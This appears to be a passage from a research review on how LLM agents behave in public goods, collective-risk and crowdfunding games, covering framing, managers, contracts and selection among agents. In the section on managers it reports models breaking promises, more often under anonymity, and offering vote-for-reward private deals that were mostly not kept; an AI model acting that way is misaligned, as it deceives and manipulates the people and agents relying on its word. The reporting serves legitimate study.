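The researchers chose five models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, including versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 without reasoning. In self-play, each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 100%. Ten games per risk level is a small sample, and many of the games came out identical.

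| Model | Average contribution, no risk | Average contribution, 10–100% risk | Games reaching the target, 10–100% risk | Share of attainable earnings lost, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6–21.6 | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7–20.1 | 77% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0–18.9 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6–39.9 | 100% | 80% |

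Every model except Grok contributed close to an equal share at all positive risks, while Grok gave far more. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped giving when the risk was zero. Players who maximised the group's average earnings would give nothing at risks below 50% and 20 units at risks above it. In the 2008 experiment, half of the human groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

The models lost earnings in different ways. Gemini's groups did almost as well as possible at risks of 50% and above, and lost earnings only at lower risks, where they contributed more than the protection was worth. Grok's groups reached the 120-unit target in about the seventh round, and each player then contributed another 13 units on average. Qwen's players gave 2 units per round for nine rounds, but 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth, which left nearly every group short. If each player had repeated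 its ninth contribution, every group would have reached the target.

At a 90% risk, a group that gives nothing keeps 4 units per player on average. Grok's groups kept 1.8 and Qwen's about 2.2, so both would have kept more by contributing nothing. Success rates alone don't show this, since Grok reached the target as reliably as Gemini did.

Strong risk aversion could also explain the steady giving at positive risks, as the researchers point out. Suppose a player values $w$ units at $w^{1-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures its dislike of risk and 0 means it doesn't mind risk at all. At a 10% risk, it prefers a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40 if

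$$20^{1-\gamma} \ge 0.9 \times 40^{1-\gamma},$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be at least about 0.85. For a player with $\gamma$ of 1 or more, the prospect of ending with nothing is so bad that any positive risk justifies paying. But no amount of risk aversion explains giving at zero risk, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40.

### Changing the wording and stating a goal

The standard prompt might itself encourage giving. It calls the pool a "climate account", describes the loss as a disaster, and presents the target as something the group must reach. It also implies twice that an equal share is 2 units per round, and it never states the player's goal.

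Removing the two hints did not significantly reduce any model's contributions. It raised Qwen's average from 18 to 35 units and Grok's to the full 40. Qwen's groups then reached the target every time, but they contributed so far above it that they earned only half as much as before.

The researchers also wrote a neutral version that used the phrase "a shared account" and did not mention a disaster or the name of the game. Another version kept this wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average contributions under each prompt.

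| Model | No risk, standard | No risk, neutral | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

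Neutral wording changed little. When given the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing when there was no risk, and Qwen contributed about three quarters less, but Grok still gave away nearly everything. Claude and Gemini can evidently work out that contributing is pointless at zero risk, but they act on this only when the prompt gives them a reason to keep their money.

However, even with this goal, most models did not adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. At a 10% risk, a player who gives nothing keeps 36 units on average even if the group fails, compared with 20 for a player who gives an equal share. Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high.

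The researchers tested only one phrasing of the selfish goal and never asked the models to maximise the group's earnings, so the drop at zero risk may come from having a clear goal, whether or not it is selfish. Grok's overpayment also depends on phrasing, since one rewording that kept all the rules and hints reduced its average contribution from 35 units to 21.

### Correct answers, unchanged contributions

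The models may give steadily because they can't work out when the target is worth reaching. To check, the researchers ran another 30 games per model and questioned one player in separate calls that did not affect the game. They asked whether a player gets more cash on average by giving 2 units every round in a group that reaches the target or by giving nothing in a group that misses it.

Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. In rounds 1 and 5 at a 10% risk, these three models answered 97% of the time that giving nothing pays more. Yet the players who answered gave an average of 20.1 units at a 10% risk and 20.3 at a 90% risk. Qwen always answered that giving nothing pays more, which is wrong at a 90% risk, and gave 18 units regardless.

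This gap does not prove that the models acted against their own judgement, because a very risk-averse player could give the same answers and still contribute. The question also states a comparison that a model would have to think of for itself when choosing a contribution. The researchers did not ask the question at zero risk, where a mismatch between answer and action would have been the strongest evidence that the models acted against their own judgement.

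### Contributions after the outcome is settled

The researchers also placed each model in a group with five scripted players. In different games, the scripts always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or followed the average of the other players. The model's best response is to give nothing when the others always give 0, because the group cannot reach the target, and also when they always give 4, because the group reaches it without the model's help. However, every model gave something in every game. The models played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and they gave exactly 20 units in each of those.

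Some of this giving may be reasonable, because the models aren't told that their partners follow a script, and giving could test how the partners respond. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled, usually after six rounds. From then on, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, and Claude and Gemini gave about one unit or less per game. Qwen gave another 8 to 12 units and Grok another 11 to 16, depending on the script. The prompt lists every past contribution but not the total, so Qwen and Grok may have failed to calculate it.

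The study's title slightly overstates its findings, because four of the models did adapt to their partners. Partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in their contributions when the scripted partners gave a fixed amount. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, accounted for at most 5%, compared with half for a player that always chose the best response. Adapting did not always help. Qwen gave 29.9 units when its partners gave nothing and 18.1 when they gave an equal share, even though its extra contributions could not save the group.

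### One missing payment in a mixed group

A group that aims for exactly 120 units has no margin for error. If everyone gives 2 units per round, the pool holds 108 before the last round and needs another 2 from each of the six players. When mixed groups reached this point, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of its last-round decisions, while Gemini did so in 0.1%. A single Qwen player was often enough to make the group fail:

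| Model in the other five seats | Target reached with six copies | Target reached with one Qwen player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% |

Claude's and Grok's groups could still reach the target without the missing payment because they tended to overpay. Of the 385 mixed games that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. If every Qwen player that gave nothing in the last round had given 2 units, and all other contributions had stayed the same, 298 of those 323 games would have succeeded.

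A generous player can also save a group from missing its target. Groups of five Qwen players and one Grok player reached the target in 25 of 30 games. But some players gave less when the others were generous. A single GPT-5.6 Luna player gave only 10.5 units alongside five Grok players, while Gemini gave 14.6 and Claude 16.1 in the same position. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped giving once the pool reached 120, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna held back earlier.

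### Which model would spread

People who deploy agents may replace low earners with copies of high earners. The researchers simulated this with the payoffs from their games. Agents formed random groups of six and tended to copy agents that earned more. The results depended on whether the whole population had six agents or 30.

With six agents, everyone is in the same group and faces the same pool and risk, so a player who gives less than its partners has higher expected earnings whenever the risk is below 100%. Selection therefore favoured Qwen, whose players usually gave slightly less than the others. At a 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the researchers had picked a model at random.

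With 30 agents, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 50% and 90%, and its groups always reached the target. The payoffs of one Qwen agent among Gemini agents help explain the difference. At a 90% risk, the Qwen agent earns 9.5 units on average and its five partners earn 9.2 each, because their group often misses the target. This puts the Qwen agent ahead in a population of six. In a population of 30, most Gemini agents are in other groups, where they earn 20, so the average Gemini agent earns about 18 units, nearly twice as much as the Qwen agent.

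At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations. The winners were less stable when agents responded only weakly to differences in earnings, or when the researchers removed one of the models. The simulation is also limited by the games it is based on, which cover five models, one set of rules and English prompts.

### Money back if the target is missed

In the collective-risk game, contributors lose their money even if the group fails. A fundraiser can instead promise to refund all contributions if the total falls short of the target, which economists call the provision point. *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs* (Damle and Gujar, 2024) traces this design to Bagnoli and Lipman.

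In the playground example, a refund removes the fear of paying for a playground that is never built. Neighbours can still free-ride, because one who pledges nothing can use the playground if the others pay for it. There are also still equilibria in which the playground isn't built. If all four neighbours have pledged $10, the missing $60 is more than any of them would add alone, so nobody gains by changing their pledge.

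Damle and Gujar describe a remedy proposed by Zubrickas, in which contributors to a failed project get their money back plus a share of a bonus fund in proportion to their pledges. With a $20 fund for the playground, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to pledge nothing, because a neighbour who pledged $1 alone would collect the whole bonus. At any total below $100, at least one neighbour gains by pledging more. Once each has pledged $25, the playground leaves each neighbour $15 better off, while a neighbour who pledged slightly less would make the project fail and collect only about $5. In theory, the project therefore goes ahead and the sponsor never has to pay the bonus.

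This reasoning works best when everyone pledges at the same time. If people can watch the total grow, they may wait until the deadline, and the project may fail in the final rush. Some later designs discourage waiting by making the bonus depend on when people pledge. Damle and Gujar show that people may also pledge as soon as they arrive if their beliefs about the project's chances change in certain ways during the campaign.

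### Backers who wait for each other

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a campaign with refunds. Fifteen copies of a model had one unit each, and a founder could launch the project once 14 copies had pledged. Backers received 1.15 units each after a launch, or got their pledges back if the project had not launched after nine rounds.

Only backers receive the reward, so this project is a private good and nobody can free-ride by staying out. A pledge costs only the interest the money would have earned in the bank. At 3% per round, five rounds of lost interest outweigh the reward. A backer therefore gains by pledging if the others are about to pledge too, but loses a little if the others keep waiting.

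Seven models ran five campaigns each, and 27 of the 35 campaigns (77%) launched. All five campaigns launched for four of the models, but none did for Claude Sonnet 5. It also failed in ten more campaigns with different terms, including five that needed only 12 backers and paid a reward of 1.25 units.

The reported welfare scores imply that, in the original five campaigns, the Sonnet group ended with about 20.1 units in total. It would have had 20.2 if nobody had ever pledged, and 22.8 if everyone had pledged and the founder had launched in the first round. The backers must have left almost all of their money in the bank. Fifteen copies of the same model, with the same instructions, failed to coordinate on an outcome that was better for all of them.

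Fu and colleagues then tested ways for backers to commit early. When backers could join a coalition that locked in their pledges, successful campaigns launched in round 1.3 on average, down from round 3.4, but Sonnet still launched none. Sonnet launched all five campaigns when the founder could pay backers for binding pledges, but the group still earned slightly less than it had without launching, probably because the pledges had sat idle for too long.

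The same seven models did much worse in a simulated bank run, where the bank failed in 77% of games. Each withdrawal weakens the bank for the customers who stay. In a refundable campaign, a backer who hesitates doesn't harm the others in this way, and they can still reach the goal in a later round.

### A threshold hidden at the start

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* includes a threshold game with a true public good and no mention of refunds. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B play 20 rounds, and each can put up to 20 tokens per round into a project. The project pays nothing until the running total reaches 800 tokens. From then on, it pays every player 40 tokens per round, including those who never contributed. The group reaches the threshold in four rounds if everyone gives the maximum, and in eight if everyone gives half.

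The prompt does not reveal the threshold. Under the game's rules, though, players learn after each round how many tokens are still missing, so they can work out the threshold from the second round on. The group has no deadline to reach the threshold before the game ends, so unlike the collective-risk game, this one has no obvious equal share per round.

Showing players one another's contributions reduced the group's total earnings, as it did in the standard public goods game with the same model. Measured in the same way, these earnings averaged 3,628 when players saw only the group's progress and 2,793 when they could see each other's contributions. If these totals include the tokens that players keep, as the prompt implies, a group that never contributed would again earn about 2,570. Full visibility would then have eliminated most of the project's benefit.

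Earnings fell to 3,057 with 40 randomly placed links between players, recovered to about 3,570 at higher levels of visibility, and fell again when all players could see each other's contributions. The researchers suggest that seeing others' contributions spreads free-riding but also helps players coordinate to reach the threshold, which would fit the mix of incentives in a threshold game. But each average comes from only 12 games, and the results varied much more at intermediate levels of visibility, so the recovery may be due to chance.

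## Managers, binding agreements and selection among agents

A refund bonus makes pledging worthwhile by changing what a contributor earns. Groups can get the same effect by agreeing on penalties for free-riders or by giving a manager the power to punish them. Other rules change only what players know, for example by letting them talk or see one another's records. Free-riding is still the most profitable choice in a single round if only information changes. Information can make contributing more profitable for a selfish player only if the others will respond in later rounds.

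### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark compares both kinds of rules, with every model told to maximise its own points. In its three-player public goods game, each player earns 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2.

Under the contract rule, each player proposes a contract that sets payments between players based on their choices. The players vote on the proposals, then decide whether to accept the winning one. Suppose a contract makes any free-rider pay 0.3 points to each of the other two players. Free-riding would otherwise earn a player 0.5 points more than contributing, but a free-rider now pays 0.6 in total, so contributing earns more whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, no one pays.

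Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. The plan might be to contribute for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise to keep the units of those who delegated. Delegating then never earns a player less than keeping their own unit, and it earns 1.5 points instead of 1 when the other two also delegate. The plan's weakness is that the mediator contributes nothing if even one player refuses to delegate.

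In the repeated game, the same players stay together and there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If the others contribute until somebody free-rides and then stop for good, a player who always contributes can expect 7.5 points, compared with 6 for one who free-rides from the start (2 in the first round and 1 in each later round).

Under the reputation rule, players meet new partners every round and see what those partners did in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows what the partners' own past partners did.

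Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller reputation rule. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory alone isn't enough to predict which outcome the models will reach. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% for universal defection to 100% for universal cooperation, averaged over the public goods game and three other dilemmas.

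| Rule | All models equally common | After high earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts were particularly well suited to the public goods game, where 94% of those proposed made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the other players did. Proposed mediators failed more often, mainly those designed by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

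Across all four games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 86% under mediation, while GPT-4o scored 24%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the group had chosen a workable mediator. The gains were less evenly spread under contracts, where Gemini without reasoning scored 114% and Claude only 56%. Scores can exceed 100% because contracts also move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

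### When partners keep changing

Reputation was much worse than repetition at sustaining cooperation, although in theory both can do it. In the first round of the public goods game, before anyone had a record, every model except the Gemini versions free-rode at least half the time. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also free-rode often in the first round when they knew they would keep the same partners.

The models then did little to reward good records. Pooled over the games, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. A selfish player has little reason to build a good record if others don't treat it better for having one.

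Reputation is harder to use in a public goods game because a contribution benefits everyone in the group. A player who withholds a contribution to punish a known free-rider also hurts the other members, who may have good records. Contracts avoid this problem by charging only the free-rider.

### A manager who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one player in a group of five the power to punish and reward the others. Each player receives 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds and gets back 0.32 tokens for each token contributed. The prompt again tells players to maximise their own earnings.

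Each round begins with public and private messages, followed by contributions. The manager sees what each player gave, while the workers see only the total. The manager can then spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker three. Every five rounds, the current manager defends its record, the candidates give speeches and may offer private deals, and the player with the most votes becomes manager.

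A worker gains 13.6 by keeping all 20 tokens. The manager can cancel that gain with five tokens of punishment, so its budget is enough to deter two complete free-riders per round. But the punishment tokens come out of the manager's own earnings, which gives a selfish manager a reason not to punish free-riders.

Seyedin and colleagues varied the models in the group, the communication channels, the way the group got its manager, the manager's pay and the visibility of punishments. Their most striking result is that Grok 3 went from cooperating in 16% of decisions without a manager to 100% with one. They count any contribution above zero as cooperation, however, and the groups without a manager could not communicate. A separate experiment added communication without a manager. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens, with copies of one model in every seat:

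| Model | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

With both channels open, Grok cooperated in 95% of decisions, so a manager could add at most five percentage points. Qwen cooperated 62% of the time when it could communicate and 56–76% when it also had a manager. Most of the apparent effect of managers therefore came from communication, which does not change payoffs. Public messages may have helped players settle on a high contribution that each expected the others to match. Private messages were less effective for every model that responded to messages.

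The estimates are also very noisy. Two of the experiments included the same condition, with no manager and no messages. Gemini cooperated in 96% of decisions in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated in 64% and 97%. Differences of 10 or 20 points elsewhere in the study could easily be due to chance.

Managers made a clearer difference in mixed groups, where players could talk whether or not they had a manager. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each leaving out a different one of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the other five did so between 80.5% and 90% of the time.

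The researchers conclude that a group without a manager can restrain one defector but not two. Four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen contributing. But Qwen was also the only habitual defector in the group that excluded Grok, and that group cooperated only 85.5% of the time. If the other four players always gave something, Qwen gave in only about 28% of rounds. Who the cooperators are seems to matter as well as how many there are, though each of these groups ran only twice.

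A manager may raise contributions without punishing anyone. In another experiment, one model permanently managed four copies of a different model. The results table lists no punishments or rewards for any of the six pairings. Qwen workers gave 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o, far more than they gave among themselves. The possibility of punishment was the same under all three managers, so it can't explain why Qwen gave less under GPT-4o. The managers' messages or their own contributions might explain the difference.

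### Promises, pay and elections

Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, converted vague promises into numbers, so the count of broken promises depends partly on how that model interpreted the messages.

When everyone could see who had punished whom and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When punishments were anonymous, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Each of these conditions had at most 500 player-rounds, so the first two figures each represent about a dozen broken promises or fewer. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that honest models begin to cheat under anonymity. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises in both conditions.

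Paying the manager 5 extra tokens per round led more models to offer private deals, such as a reward in return for a vote. Only Claude and Qwen offered them when the manager had no salary. Once the salary was added, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, while GPT-4o still offered none. Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 player-rounds. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow from vote to reward.

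Elections almost never changed the manager. Groups whose agents all used the same model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. The researchers treat this as a failure of accountability, because challengers split the vote and the incumbent won. But most of these groups were already contributing well, so voters may have had little reason to want a new manager.

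### Copying the agents that earn most

People can also change how agents behave by choosing which ones to deploy. If users copy whoever earns the most, as in the simulations based on the collective-risk game, free-riding agents may spread even though everyone would be better off without them.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. Running code instead of querying a model every round made it practical to simulate large populations.

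In the public goods game, a player either contributes one unit or keeps it, and the program doubles the pool and shares it equally. A game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others contributed in the previous round. The population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After every user has played four games, user $i$ looks at a random other user $j$ and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

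$$p_{i\to j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}} .$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two users' earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, which sets how strongly earnings affect copying, is 1. Users with equal earnings copy each other half the time, and even the largest possible gap raises the probability to only 73%. The bias toward copying higher earners is therefore small in one generation, but the researchers ran 2,000 generations. Random changes, with a 0.25% chance each for model and attitude, kept any type from disappearing permanently.

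The table shows the final 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs. The other two games are a threshold game, in which half the group must contribute each round, and one with a shared resource that players can exhaust. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible group earnings to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
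|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each player earns 1 unit per round if nobody contributes and 2 if everyone does. Groups of 64 ended up with about 1.04 units per player, almost as little as if nobody had contributed. By then, 65% of users had GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish attitude.

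Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some of them consist entirely of collective users. If the population starts evenly split, a collective user has a one-in-eight chance of being in an all-collective group of four, and practically no chance in a group of 64. But this can help only if strategies respond to what others do. Among players who always contribute or always keep, the keepers earn more on average in randomly formed groups of any size, because they face the same mix of partners and give nothing up. Many of the collective strategies were conditional. Gemini's typically most resembled a rule of contributing only if all three other players had contributed in the previous round, which leaves a free-rider nothing to exploit after the first round.

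Because the multiplier stays at 2, a player gets back 0.5 for each unit contributed in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The results therefore can't show how much of the collapse comes from having more players and how much from the lower return.

Selection favors cooperation more in two-player games, where players can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also had models write strategies, but for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and let the successful ones spread. Cooperative strategies kept an advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

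The choice of model can matter even in two-player games. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated donation game over ten generations. The top half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while copies of GPT-4o ended up defecting against each other. However, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that newcomers may drift towards certain strategies whether or not those strategies earn more. Willis and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they draw new strategies from fixed sets, and their random changes favour neither attitude.

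### Selection under different rules

The same pressure can favour contributing when the rules reward it. Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which models with above-average earnings became more common. This removed most of the little cooperation in the one-shot games, but raised cooperation to nearly 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest earnings when all models were equally common, but its earnings fell as the mix of models changed, so it finished second from last.

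Repetition might work less well in large groups. Willis and colleagues also ran games of many rounds, yet contributions collapsed in groups of 64. One player among 64 has little influence on what the others see, and nobody can single out a free-rider. Contracts and fines don't depend on that influence, although agreeing on them may be harder with 64 players than with three.

Developers could instead reward agents for what their group achieves, but this doesn't guarantee that the agents will contribute to every group. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective reward. Its contributions in a public goods game peaked at training step 100, collapsed by step 150 and had only partly recovered by step 200. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. In another test, the model divided tokens between itself, its own team and a pool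 that benefited all eight agents. The shared pool never received more than 1% of the tokens.

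## Whether results survive new wording and predict behaviour outside the game

A game's name can affect contributions as much as a new rule does, even though, unlike contracts and managers, it doesn't change what players earn or know. If a model's contribution depends on the wording, a laboratory result may not hold for the same game in another prompt, let alone for a decision about real money.

### Teamwork or taxation

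In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how the game's name affects GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. They wanted to reproduce effects known from people, so that policymakers might one day test ideas on simulated citizens. In each of ten single-round games, four agents had $20 each and an own return of 0.4. The researchers told two agents they were playing the "Teamwork Game" and the other two that they were playing the "Taxation Game".

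The agents gave on average more than 60% of their money under the first name and less than 40% under the second. In a 2014 experiment with 100 people, the averages were 60% and 40%, so the name had a larger effect on the agents than on people, in the same direction. Each average for the agents comes from only 20 contributions.

Sreedhar and colleagues also ran five games with private contributions and five in which players could overhear one another. The agents gave about 35% in private and 60% in the open, whereas a review of 71 human studies found a difference of 6 percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.016 is consistent with a test that treats all 40 contributions as independent. But players in the open games took turns, so a generous first contribution could raise the rest of the group's. Five games per condition are too few to establish the size of the effect. The groups of Qwen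 2.5 7B described earlier showed the opposite effect, giving less when they could see one another's contributions.

To check whether the model was just repeating published results, the researchers borrowed sentences from an experiment on a different game. Agents given lines such as "we are family" contributed about 65%, and agents given lines such as "I want to profit" contributed about 30%. This makes it unlikely that the model was repeating results from one particular public goods study. However, the sentences nearly state a goal, and a model can follow a goal without having learned how such sentences affect people.

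In a five-round version of the game, contributions fell from 75% to 55% among players told it was called "Teamwork" and rose from 30% to 45% among those told it was called "Taxation". Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the effect of the name fades, as similar effects do in people. But players who were told different names for the game shared groups, so they may just have adjusted to one another.

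### Smaller changes to the prompt

Rewording a prompt often has less effect when the new wording doesn't suggest a particular attitude. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B gave 94.0% of its tokens, compared with 93.5% under the original prompt, although they ran the new version only once. Neutral rewording also had little effect in the collective-risk game.

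In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) compared a formal prompt with a conversational one across six games. They scored each result from 0 at the social optimum to 1 at the selfish equilibrium, and scores under the two prompts differed by an average of only 0.007. The wording may still have affected individual models or games, because increases in some can cancel decreases in others when averaged.

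A suggested amount can matter more. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models in a one-shot threshold game where four players needed to contribute a total of 60 tokens. The prompt showed a default contribution of 0, 15 or 30 tokens, which the model could change. The researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each possible answer with the probability it assigned when the prompt suggested nothing.

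Models were more likely to choose an amount when it was pre-filled, both in the threshold game and in one where players take tokens from a shared resource. The size of the effect depended on the sentence around the number, and the same model could follow a pre-filled amount with one wording and almost ignore it with another. Inviting the model to choose any number it preferred weakened the effect in both games. Calling the number a suggestion from the system strengthened it in the resource game but not in the threshold game.

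The suggestion had a stronger effect when the suggested amount differed from the model's usual choice. This is partly because an answer that already has a probability of 80% can gain only 20 percentage points. The researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models, so the results don't show whether those models would follow the suggestion after working through the payoffs.

Translating the prompt can also change behaviour, but the effect of language is hard to separate from that of other changes in the prompt. Han and colleagues found that each model's sensitivity to the size of the stakes differed by a factor of about two between languages. They don't attribute this difference to language itself, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts also stated the objective differently.

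People's contributions also depend on how the game is presented, though not always in the same way. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) notes that earlier studies of framing had mixed results. In its own experiments, some players started with their money already in the pool and had to withdraw it to keep it. How this changed the effectiveness of punishment depended mainly on whether players could contribute part of their money or had to choose all or nothing.

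### Predicting one wording from another

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* tests how well a model's behaviour under some wordings predicts its behaviour under a new one. It separates a prompt into $x$ (the features that affect payoffs) and $z$ (everything else, such as the story and the players' names). Behaviour is portable if it depends on the prompt only through $x$. A model whose behaviour is portable may contribute more when the return rises, but not when the same game appears in a different story.

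The researchers used seven one-shot games, including a public goods game, and wrote 40 versions of each with the same payoff structure. They ran GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 through these versions with many different payoff values. They then fitted two regressions that predict a model's choice from the payoff values alone, one using data from some of the wordings and the other using data only from a new wording. They used both regressions to predict the same held-out choices under the new wording. If behaviour is portable across wordings, the two sets of predictions should agree, apart from sampling error.

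To compare them, the researchers sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins and calculated the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a,b}\left|P(a,b)-Q(a,b)\right| .$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of test cases in which the model chose $a$ and the first regression's prediction fell in bin $b$, and $Q(a,b)$ is the same share for the second regression. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

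| Game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-player games shown as payoff tables | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

The average distance over all seven games was 0.35. Behaviour carried over well in choices about risk and much less well in games about sharing and cooperation. Asking the models to reason first lowered the distance from about 0.50 to 0.43 in the public goods game, but raised it in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well in three games, but the researchers didn't test it on public goods.

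A distance of 0.46 may overstate the practical difference, because it measures the largest possible disagreement on any score between 0 and 1, and a small change in a prediction counts in full if it crosses the edge of a bin. The ordinary prediction error, averaged over all the games, was only about 3% higher with the regression from other wordings, and about 1% higher when the models reasoned first.

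Both measures can be right, because individual choices are noisy, and a shift too small to matter for one choice can matter a great deal for a large group. Suppose a model's contributions vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 tokens, and a new wording raises the average by 1 token. Using the old average to predict a single contribution then increases the typical error from 5 to $\sqrt{5^2+1^2}\approx 5.1$ tokens, or 2%. But the total from 1,000 such agents would be about 1,000 tokens higher than predicted, while independent random variation would typically move it by only about 160.

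The researchers also argue that behaviour which depends on the wording can't be fully aligned with what a user wants. If the user has exactly one best response to each set of payoffs, a model that always chooses it must behave the same way under every wording. This assumes the user doesn't care about the story, but a user may prefer giving to a clinic over giving to an office party, even when the payoffs are equal. Consistency across wordings also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model that always gives nothing is consistent too.

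### From games to team projects

Kumar and colleagues tested whether behaviour in games predicts how well models work together on a larger task. Their public goods game had two groups of five players with 10 tokens each. Players could keep their tokens or put them in a pool for their own group or a global pool for all ten players. The program doubled the group pool and multiplied the global pool by 1.5, so a token returned 0.4 to its contributor from the group pool and 0.15 from the global one. They used the average contribution to the group pool as the predictor.

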